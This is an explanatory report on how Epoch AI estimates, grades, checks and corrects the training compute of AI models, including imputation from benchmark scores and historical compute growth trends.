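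The same problem applies to estimates of a whole company's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, that hardware could perform about 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about six times the 9.4 × 10²⁶ estimated for GPT-6 Astra, the highest figure for any model. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing such estimates for five leading developers, but they combine research, training and serving users, so readers can't tell from them how much went into any one model.

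The company that owns a data center may not be the one using it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so anyone who assumed that xAI was training its next model there would have attributed the compute to the wrong company. A single site's capacity also doesn't always limit a model's compute, because a developer can train in several data centers or move a partly trained model to a larger one.

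## Estimates from benchmark scores

Some companies disclose nothing about a model's design or hardware, but anyone with access to the model can still test it. Epoch's staff can estimate its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute they know. Epoch used this method, which it calls imputation, for several of the best-known models of 2024, including GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10²⁵). In *Compute-intensive models*, an older copy of part of Epoch's database, the compute notes for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are one sentence each, explaining that the figure comes from benchmark scores.

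### Reading a curve backwards

A chart of benchmark scores against compute, with each step along the horizontal axis a factor of ten, usually looks like a stretched S. The smallest models do little better than guessing. Scores then climb, and they flatten again when few questions are left to get right. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each benchmark separately, using models with known compute. A simple version is the logistic curve:

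score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀ C at which a model gets half the questions right, and k is the steepness. For a multiple-choice test, the curve should start at the guessing rate instead of zero. To estimate an unknown model's compute, staff read the curve in the other direction:

log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

They do this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and take the median of the results. If they know anything else about the developer's computing resources, they combine it with that median.

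This example uses invented numbers. Four reference models have known training compute, and a fifth has only benchmark scores. On all three benchmarks, ten times the compute triples the ratio of right to wrong answers, so k is ln 3, or about 1.1.

| Invented model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 25% | 4% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 75% | 25% | 90% |
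| 10²⁶ FLOP | 90% | 50% | 96% |
| Unknown model's score | 80% | 40% | 92% |
| Compute read from the curve | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

On benchmark A, the unknown model's ratio of right to wrong answers is four. The curve reaches a ratio of one at 10²⁴ FLOP and three at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a ratio of four corresponds to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the median of the three estimates. The mean is higher, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because of the high estimate from benchmark B. The model might do unusually well on B because its developer trained it on similar questions, and the median limits the effect of one such result.

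Staff can test the method on models with known compute, using leave-one-out cross-validation. They leave out one model, fit the curves to the others, estimate the missing model's compute from its scores and compare the estimate with the true figure. With the invented data, the estimate would always be exactly right because every reference model lies on the curves, which is not true of real models.

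### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI published these tests with its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the last three tests, it left out the whole Llama 3 family so that the curves couldn't rely on closely related models.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
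| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch reports that the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven factors in the table also average 2.2, so the result seems to be based on seven tests of six models. All six are open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whereas Epoch mostly needs the method for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those companies train differently, the error could be larger than in the tests.

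The choice of an S-shaped curve comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). It covered 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and two large collections of questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Epoch fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to predict the scores of larger ones. Across a tenfold increase in compute, predictions of overall scores were off by 6 percentage points on average. Scores on individual tasks were much harder to predict, and a few predictions had very large errors, which is a good reason to use many benchmarks.

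The effect of a 6-point error in a benchmark score on the compute estimate depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a 6-point error changes the estimate by a factor of about three. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, scores rose by 17 points per tenfold increase, so the same error would change the estimate by a factor of 2.3, but the MATH scores were much more scattered around the trend.

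For a few closed models, the estimates can be compared with other evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, Epoch's estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a cost of about $51 million, which is consistent with Amodei's statement. However, his phrase is vague enough that an estimate half as large would also have been consistent with it.

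The benchmark-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is below even the low end of the hardware-based estimate. Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster and the training time than about the number of operations.

### The efficiency assumption

Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores only works if the model got about as much performance out of its compute as the reference models did. A high score can come from more compute or from better algorithms and data, and we can't tell which from the score alone. If the model is three times as efficient as the reference models, the compute estimate will be about three times too high.

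To limit this error for the leading models of 2024, Epoch fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept only reference models that scored at least as well for their compute. Less efficient models, most of them older, would have made high scores appear to need more compute than they did by then. Epoch thought GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more efficient than Llama 3, so even the remaining reference models may have been somewhat too inefficient. The cutoff also left fewer models to fit the curves to.

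Reference models go out of date quickly. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* converted its results for several score ranges into a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times in the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. The participant found this plausible or slightly high, but thought it overstated algorithmic progress. The cause of the fall hardly matters for imputation. If the compute needed falls 16 times a year, using reference models three months older than the unknown model would double the estimate. This is why Epoch didn't impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the other models.

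Benchmark scores can also lead to underestimates. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one on far more text than would give the best score for the compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter. This took more compute than the model's scores suggest, which may explain why the estimate in the test above was half the true figure. The 2023 study avoided this problem by first using each model's parameter and token counts to calculate how much compute an ideally proportioned model would need for the same result. Staff can't make that adjustment when those counts are secret.

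### Reasoning models and distillation

Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between training compute and benchmark scores more than any gradual improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training techniques behind reasoning models can replace about nine-tenths of pretraining without lowering performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. A curve fitted to models like the first would overestimate the second model's compute about ninefold. Epoch stresses that the estimated saving is rough and depends on the benchmark.

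Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, so ranking the two models' compute by those scores would probably give the wrong order. The same can happen between two non-reasoning models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

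Reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer a question, and longer reasoning often raises the score. One model can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark, although its training compute is fixed. Epoch said it did not impute training compute for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because of this extra compute.

Distillation causes a similar error, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers can score higher than other models trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch estimated GPT-4o mini at 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.05 × 10²⁵. If OpenAI trained it partly on a larger model's outputs, its own training compute could be below that interval. This is less of a concern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Amodei wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Epoch graded both entries Speculative, the grade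 with the widest margin of error.

### Scores near the floor or ceiling

Scores contain little information about compute at either end of the curve. Denain found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some do worse because they misunderstand the format of the questions. A score of 25%, the guessing rate, could therefore come from a model trained with almost any amount of compute below that level.

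Near the top of a benchmark's scale, small differences in score become large differences in estimated compute. On the invented benchmark C, a score of 92% would give an estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a score of 95% would give 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A few wrongly marked questions or a different way of phrasing the prompt could easily account for those three points. Newer, harder benchmarks solve this problem only once enough models with known compute have been tested on them.

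*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so that easy tests can distinguish between weak models and hard tests between strong ones. The method doesn't assume a relationship between training compute and performance. Epoch's Capabilities Index, another combined scale, covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Fitting training compute to a combined scale would reduce the problem of saturated tests, but the estimates would still depend on the models being equally efficient.

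Tests of factual knowledge may indicate a model's size more reliably than tests of reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that models can achieve the same reasoning skills with ever fewer parameters, while an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, has to be stored. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and fitted the relationship between the share of correct answers and parameter count across 93 open-weight models. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, though the 90% interval was about a factor of three in either direction. Newer models did not know significantly more than older models of the same size, so the older ones can still serve as references. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests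 how well a model can continue well-known texts and uses the results to derive a lower bound on its size.

Both methods estimate the number of parameters, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens. Mixture-of-experts models are harder still, because compute depends on the active parameters, while Li found that knowledge follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number.

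### Scores as a screening test

Judging whether a model is likely to exceed a compute threshold takes less precision than estimating its compute. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for any that matched the lowest scores among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which it believed to be above the threshold. For Chinese models, it also used two leaderboards focused on China and examined every model that scored above those known to be just below 10²⁵ FLOP. In mid-2025, the resulting list had 33 models, seven with figures based on benchmark scores alone.

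Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them by users' preferences. Training Meta's Movie Gen took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better videos, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch put both models above 10²⁵ FLOP without giving a figure. It couldn't confidently place another 22 models, of various kinds, on either side of that threshold.

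### Circularity

Epoch AI warns against using compute figures estimated from benchmark scores to study how compute affects benchmark performance. Suppose a new model scores 80% on the invented benchmark A after only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Estimating its compute from that score would give 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is exactly on the curve for older models. A researcher who added this estimate to a chart of scores against compute would miss that the new model was three times as efficient as the older ones. The compute figures for newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 didn't come from their scores, which is the only reason Denain could see that they outperformed older models with equal compute.

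Users can filter out such entries with the field for the estimation method. An entry can list several methods, so a careful filter removes every entry that lists benchmarks, even alongside other methods. For example, Epoch combined benchmark scores with guesses about the hardware to estimate 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Other estimates depend on benchmark scores less directly, and a user would have to read the notes to notice. Epoch raised Inflection-2.5's figure to match its predecessor's because the newer model had better scores. It also based its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly on the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

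*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, shows how a finding can depend on a few estimated values. Across 17 models, larger ones tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.56. Three of the 17 were closed models with estimated parameter counts that nobody outside the companies could check. Without them, none of the correlations between size and answer quality was statistically significant. Removing three models also leaves less data, so this doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong or circular.

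### Use for models of 2025 and 2026

Epoch's documentation still describes imputing compute from benchmark scores, but Epoch seems to have largely stopped doing this after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 is the newest model with an imputed figure on Epoch's mid-2025 list. Epoch based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, on Anthropic's statement about cost, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on the likely scale of earlier models. No model released in 2026 is known to have an imputed figure.

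Most leading models are now reasoning models. Fitting new curves for them would require reasoning models with known training compute, all tested with similar amounts of reasoning per answer. Few developers publish enough information for that, so many recent models have no compute estimate.

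## How entries are graded, checked and corrected

A compute figure can come from a technical report, a calculation, a leak or a set of benchmark scores, so Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence grade. In June 2024 it redefined the grades as 90% confidence intervals, meaning that the true value should fall within a grade's range for about nine in ten entries with that grade.

| Grade | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
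|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | A technical paper that gives the number of chips and the training time |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, the size of a data center |
| Speculative | About 30 times either way | 3.3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ | A comparison with models of similar ability |

On the database's main page, Epoch AI leaves out the 90% confidence level and describes Confident entries as "accurate within a factor of 3x". Even if all 1,429 compute figures had perfectly calibrated grades, about 140 of the true values would be outside their ranges. Most of the others would be well inside them. If errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, half of the Confident figures would be within a factor of 1.6 of the truth, and half of the Speculative ones within a factor of about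 4.

### One grade for three values

Each entry has one grade, which applies to the most uncertain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size. Compute is usually the most uncertain. But if a developer reports its compute exactly and staff have to guess the dataset size, the entry could be graded Likely. A researcher who keeps only Confident entries would then lose an exact compute figure.

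In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) counted the grades in a February 2025 copy of Epoch's notable models data. Of the 234 entries graded Confident, 68 had no training compute value, because blank fields don't affect the grade.

In their copy, 491 of the 897 notable models had the confidence status "unknown" instead of a grade, including 157 of the 451 with a compute figure. By November 2026, 95% of all entries had something in the confidence field, but Epoch AI allows other statuses there besides the three grades. A filled field therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged the entry's accuracy.

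### Grading by margin and by source

The evidence in the table comes from a different set of definitions, which Our World in Data shows with its chart of notable models and attributes to Epoch. These definitions are based on the source of each estimate. A Confident estimate needs specific technical details from a reliable source. A Likely estimate uses the same methods with less reliable inputs. A Speculative estimate is a best guess that may change substantially as more information comes out.

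The two sets often lead to the same grade. In Epoch's example of a Confident estimate, a lab discloses in a technical paper that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 16-bit precision and 30% to 50% utilization, that training run would use between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range well within a factor of three.

The definitions lead to different grades for GPT-4's training compute estimate. Epoch AI's documentation treats the estimate as Speculative, but the reports behind it included a detailed leak, which is grounds for a grade of Likely under the source-based definitions.

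Estimates from benchmark scores can receive a lower grade than their intervals imply. Under the source-based definitions, these estimates are Speculative because they rely on comparisons with other models. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4o mini extends less than a factor of three in either direction from the estimate, which by itself would make the compute figure Confident, but Epoch graded the entry Speculative. Epoch may have doubted its own interval, since reference models can differ from the model in question in ways the calculation misses.

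Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses another set of labels: high-precision, low-precision and speculative. It marks GPT-4 as low-precision. Anyone who combines the list with the main database has to decide how the labels correspond.

Before June 2024, the grades depended on how many assumptions staff had made. According to Epoch AI's 2024 guide, a Confident estimate needed no significant assumptions, while a Speculative one relied on several that could be wrong. The changelog doesn't record whether staff regraded older entries when the intervals were introduced, and it has no entry for the source-based definitions.

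A database could record where a figure came from separately from its margin of error. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for discovering scaling laws, sorts compute figures into four classes: reported by the source, derived under documented assumptions, a stand-in measured in something other than FLOP, and unavailable. The distinction matters because column names can be misleading, as in one of its datasets, where a column called "cost_flops" contained parameter counts.

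Epoch's database has a field for the estimation method, which Our World in Data reduces to two categories. Our World in Data counts a figure as reported by the developer if "Reported" is among the methods listed. It counts all other figures as estimated by Epoch, including a few whose method Epoch hasn't recorded.

### The Llama 2-70B cross-check

Staff can test an estimate by calculating it in two ways. Epoch AI's notes for Llama 2-70B contain both calculations in full. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips for this model. Epoch used a peak speed of 311.84 trillion FLOP/s and assumed 40% utilization:

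1,720,320 × 3,600 × 311.84 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta also reported 70 billion parameters and one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so staff could count operations:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The results differ by 9%. The entry records about 8.1 × 10²³, roughly halfway between them, and Epoch graded it Confident.

This agreement is good evidence against a large mistake in either calculation. The two figures would match exactly if the chips had run at 43.5% utilization, which is normal for a large run. Entering 20 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion would have raised the required utilization to 435%, which is impossible. The check would also catch an entry that confused chip-hours with hours, or total with active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

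This check could miss smaller errors. Any utilization from 30% to 50% is plausible, so the token count could be about 15% too high or 30% too low without making the hardware figures look implausible. The check is therefore precise enough to support a Confident grade, but not to establish which of the two results is better.

Agreement between the two calculations also can't show whether Meta's report is complete, because the hours, parameters and tokens all come from Meta. Both calculations cover only pretraining, so they would agree equally well however much compute, if any, Meta used for fine-tuning. Under Epoch's definition, the compute figure should include fine-tuning.

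The hours and the token count are at least different kinds of information, so a typing error in one wouldn't affect the other. The check is weaker for Llama 3.1 405B because the notes in *Compute-intensive models* compare Meta's reported total with an estimate from the rule of six, which Meta may well have used to calculate that total.

Llama 2-70B's entry also gives a utilization of 0.4191975017. Its ten decimal places come from dividing the recorded 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP by what the chips could have done at a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, not from a precise measurement. Because the utilization is calculated from the compute figure, it can't be used to check that figure.

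### Checks across many entries

Morand and colleagues, who needed chip-hours to estimate the environmental impact of training, ran a similar test on 119 notable models. For each model, they divided the training compute by the chip's peak speed to get the fewest chip-hours the work could have taken, then divided this by the actual chip-hours to get the implied utilization. They treated any utilization above 100% or below 10% as an anomaly.

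The test found 19 anomalies, or 16% of the models. Many were fine-tuned models, for which Epoch's compute figure includes the base model's training but its training time doesn't. Others had a compute figure based on a different peak speed from the manufacturer's. Morand and colleagues called both kinds benign because they could use the recorded hours instead. But a wrong peak speed would make the compute figure wrong by the same factor, which matters to anyone who needs that figure.

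For the other 100 models, chip-hours and compute corresponded closely, with an average utilization of about 27%. A statistical model based on compute and peak speed explained 98% of the variation in chip-hours on a logarithmic scale. This fit is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the models vary so much in size that even errors of a factor of two would hardly reduce it. Some of the agreement is also circular. If staff had estimated a model's compute from its chip-hours, the test would reproduce the utilization they had assumed.

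Comparing two kinds of evidence can also expose errors in developers' own figures. Training software often counts operations with a built-in formula. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compared utilization based on these counts with utilization measured on the chips, and traced the biggest disagreements to two mistakes in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The mistakes affected 82 jobs.

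In one of those jobs, a mixture-of-experts model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula counted the experts' arithmetic as if they worked with all 2,048, which would overstate it about fourfold. The other mistake affected models that combine several types of layer. Leaving out the 82 jobs raised the correlation between the two measures of utilization from 0.53 to 0.78.

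Epoch grades an entry Confident if the developer reports all three values. That is usually reasonable, but a developer can unknowingly publish a wrong total copied from faulty software. This is most likely with unusual designs, because the formulas were written for standard ones.

### Review by staff and readers

Readers can check an entry themselves if it shows its evidence. About 99% of entries link to a source, preferably a paper or technical report, but only 45% have notes that explain a value. The notes are free text, so their usefulness varies. Llama 2-70B's note lets readers repeat both calculations, while a note that only names the method gives them nothing to test. When estimates for the 2017 Transformer conflicted, outsiders could find the mistake only because Epoch had published every step of its calculation.

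Epoch AI asks readers to report mistakes by email. Its overview of the database lists "auditing accuracy" among the processes that the documentation describes. The guide from early 2024 is still the fullest public account of those processes.

According to that guide, a reviewer first filled in any missing mandatory fields, then checked whether the model was much larger or smaller than its peers or used much more or less compute than others from the same year. Next, the reviewer checked the confidence grade. The more confident the grade, the more precisely the reviewer should be able to verify the values. Finally, the reviewer checked that the calculations followed Epoch's rules.

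Reviewers didn't have to repeat all the work, although Epoch advised them to spot-check a new contributor's entries thoroughly. Comparing a figure with those for other models from the same year easily catches one that is a thousand times too high. It is much less likely to catch a threefold error, because those models differ by far more than that. Unusual figures are also more likely to be rechecked than wrong ones that fit the trend, which matters if researchers use the data to measure growth.

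Someone who found a mistake in an entry would comment on the cell containing it, explain the problem and, ideally, suggest a new estimate. A reviewer would decide which value was right and update the entry. If nobody could supply a correct value, the reviewer changed the entry's status to "Wrong", which removed it from the notable list until somebody fixed it. If someone proposed additional data and a reviewer objected, the proposer had a week to respond before the reviewer could reject the edit.

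The guide also called for the database manager to arrange occasional spot checks and have the reviewers record what they found. It didn't specify how many entries to check or what error rate was acceptable.

Epoch AI has published an error rate for one field, the automatically labelled number format. Its documentation gives the 4% on 192 models mentioned earlier, while its original analysis reports that the program got eight of 194 hand-labelled rows wrong. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

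The mistakes mostly involved models whose format had to be inferred, for example from the chips available at the time or the software's default settings. Sometimes the language model gave its answer with too much confidence when sources disagreed, or drew a firm conclusion from weak evidence. It found a format for only 272 of the 837 notable models. A wrong label matters most for hardware-based estimates.

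### Corrections to compute figures

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Inflection-2.5's training compute from 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure implied by the developer's comparison with GPT-4, to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP because the lower figure conflicted with its entry for the older Inflection-2. The new estimate matches that entry and is just high enough to put Inflection-2.5 on Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

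Epoch resolved the conflict by changing its estimate for Inflection-2.5, but it could have raised its estimate for GPT-4 instead, since either could have been wrong. If Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute and at least 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 must have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only 19% above Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ and well within its margin of error.

New evidence doesn't always lead to a visible correction. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores. At $2 per H100-hour, 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, that much compute would cost about $90 million. In a September 2025 article, Epoch used $200 million as a rough figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining, and added in a footnote that it expected the training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. Under the same assumptions, $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The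 article doesn't mention the earlier estimate.

Some figures are provisional from the start. Epoch listed Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while Meta was still training it. Epoch marked the estimate as preliminary but high-precision, presumably because Meta had disclosed the model's size and the amount of training data. The high-precision label doesn't cover the possibility that a developer stops training early or trains for longer than planned.

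Developers also correct their own figures. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. It originally estimated compute with calflops, a program that counts operations. Calflops had left out the multiplications that attention uses to compare items and combine the results, so the researchers derived their own formula and recalculated the affected runs.

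The size of such an error depends on the data. For a hypothetical table with 1,000 rows, 500 of them labelled, and 20 columns, and a model that represents each cell with 128 numbers, the missing multiplications would make up about 35% of the arithmetic in the model's main layers, by the paper's formula. The share would be smaller for a table with fewer rows and columns. The correction therefore changed runs by different amounts, and evaluations the researchers had made at set compute budgets no longer matched those budgets.

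### No public history of values

These cases are hard to find because Epoch has no public record of changes to individual values. Its changelog has three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and all describe changes to the documentation or the way the data is presented. If a compute figure changes, the new download simply contains the new number.

Epoch should have much of the information needed for such a history. According to the 2024 guide, a program saved a copy of the main table to Epoch's own storage every month. Each entry also had a field for the date of its last change, which is missing from the current list of fields. That field wouldn't have helped much, because any edit, such as a new citation count, would reset the date.

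Outside copies can fill some of the gap. Our World in Data keeps dated versions of its charts, including a training compute chart from 2 December 2026. *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts training data from the same dataset and has an archived version from 10 December 2025. Comparing two versions of a chart would show which figures changed, but not why. These charts also include only notable models.

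Researchers who need stable numbers have to save their own copies. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits AI forecasts using compute values frozen on 12 August 2026. The audit records releases, results, revisions and corrections as separate dated events, and gives each substantive measurement a source and an evidence grade. A compute database could similarly record each new estimate as a new event, keeping the old estimate visible along with the reason for replacing it.

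### Testing the 90% intervals

Epoch hasn't published a test of whether nine in ten true values are within the ranges its grades imply. The most direct test would be to find entries that staff graded before the developer disclosed the real figure, and count how many of the real figures were within the range. With 100 such entries and accurate grades, about ten figures should be outside, though chance could easily produce as few as four or as many as 16. The test would need the original estimates, which is another reason to keep a history.

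Staff could also test their estimates by hiding values they already have and estimating them as if they were missing. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training 5,227 widely downloaded models, did this to check its three levels of uncertainty. Its margin is 5–15% for estimates based on direct or reliable data, 40–70% if the hardware and its efficiency have to be filled in, and 90–150% if the compute is a guess based on parameter count. The errors in the test were consistent with these margins.

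Epoch has done similar tests only for estimates from benchmark scores. In all seven tests it published, the estimate was off by no more than a factor of five, far inside the Speculative range. That range may be wider than necessary for open-weight models like those in the tests.

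## How added entries changed the estimated growth of training compute

In 2018, OpenAI found that training compute was growing by a factor of 11.5 a year. Since 2022, most estimates for prominent models have been between 4 and 5.5. Much of the difference comes from which models researchers added and how they grouped them, though developers also changed how fast they scaled up.

### Fitting a line to the data

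To estimate growth, researchers plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fit a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Growth by a constant factor each year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The equation of the line is log₁₀ C = a + bt, where C is training compute in FLOP, t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope in orders of magnitude per year. Least squares, the usual method for fitting the line, minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

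The slope converts into the two units that most studies use:

growth per year = 10ᵇ

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b ≈ 3.61 / b

A slope of 0.70 means that compute grows 5 times a year, or doubles every 5.2 months. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over three years compute grows about 1,500 times at a doubling time of 3.4 months but only about 120 times at 5.2 months.

The fitted line describes the trend across the whole group, but individual models can be far from it. Epoch AI tested its 2024 fit by predicting models it had left out, and the mean squared error for notable models was 3.27. That corresponds to a typical error of 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60.

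Most of the studies measure the uncertainty of the slope with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and fit the line again. After several hundred or a thousand repetitions, the spread of the slopes gives a confidence interval. The interval shows how much the slope depends on which models happened to be in the data, but it doesn't account for any kind of model that the compilers missed altogether.

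### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a version of the 2018 analysis, gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, which it describes as roughly a factor of 10 each year. The exact conversion is a factor of 11.5. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet in September 2012. Calculating from those two systems alone gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, almost the same as the published figure for all 15 systems. For the older systems in its addendum, from 1959 to 2012, OpenAI found that compute doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 each year.

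Alex Lyzhov added seven entries in 2021, and they suggested that growth in training compute had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Under OpenAI's trend, compute would have grown about 600-fold in the 31 months between them. Sevilla and colleagues summarize Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

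Their own 2022 study had 123 milestone systems. They left out a few with unusually little compute and divided the rest into three groups. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months among the 19 systems from before 2010. They split systems from 2010 onwards into "large-scale" and "regular-scale" models by comparing each with others published at about the same time. Compute doubled every 5.7 months for the 72 regular-scale models and every 9.9 months for the 16 large-scale ones. For all 98 models from 2010 onwards, it doubled every 5.6 months, or grew by a factor of 4.4 a year.

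By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. Training compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.1 per year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. For models in the top 10 by compute at release, it grew by a factor of 5.3 per year over the same period. Epoch recommended summarizing recent growth as a factor of 4 to 5 per year.

A later Epoch AI page includes 428 notable models, the newest from September 2025. Its headline puts the growth of training compute at 4.4 times a year, but the regression underneath gives 4.7, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch may have updated only one of the two figures. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported growth of about 4.3 times a year for notable models since 2010.

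*Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI last updated the page on 5 November 2026, but the trend may be older. Epoch AI also reports that the trend line has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that would take 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would end in autumn 2025.

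| Analysis | Models | Period | Times per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | Largest models, after seven additions | 2018–2020 | Under 1.4 | Over 24 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5 | 21.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
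| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
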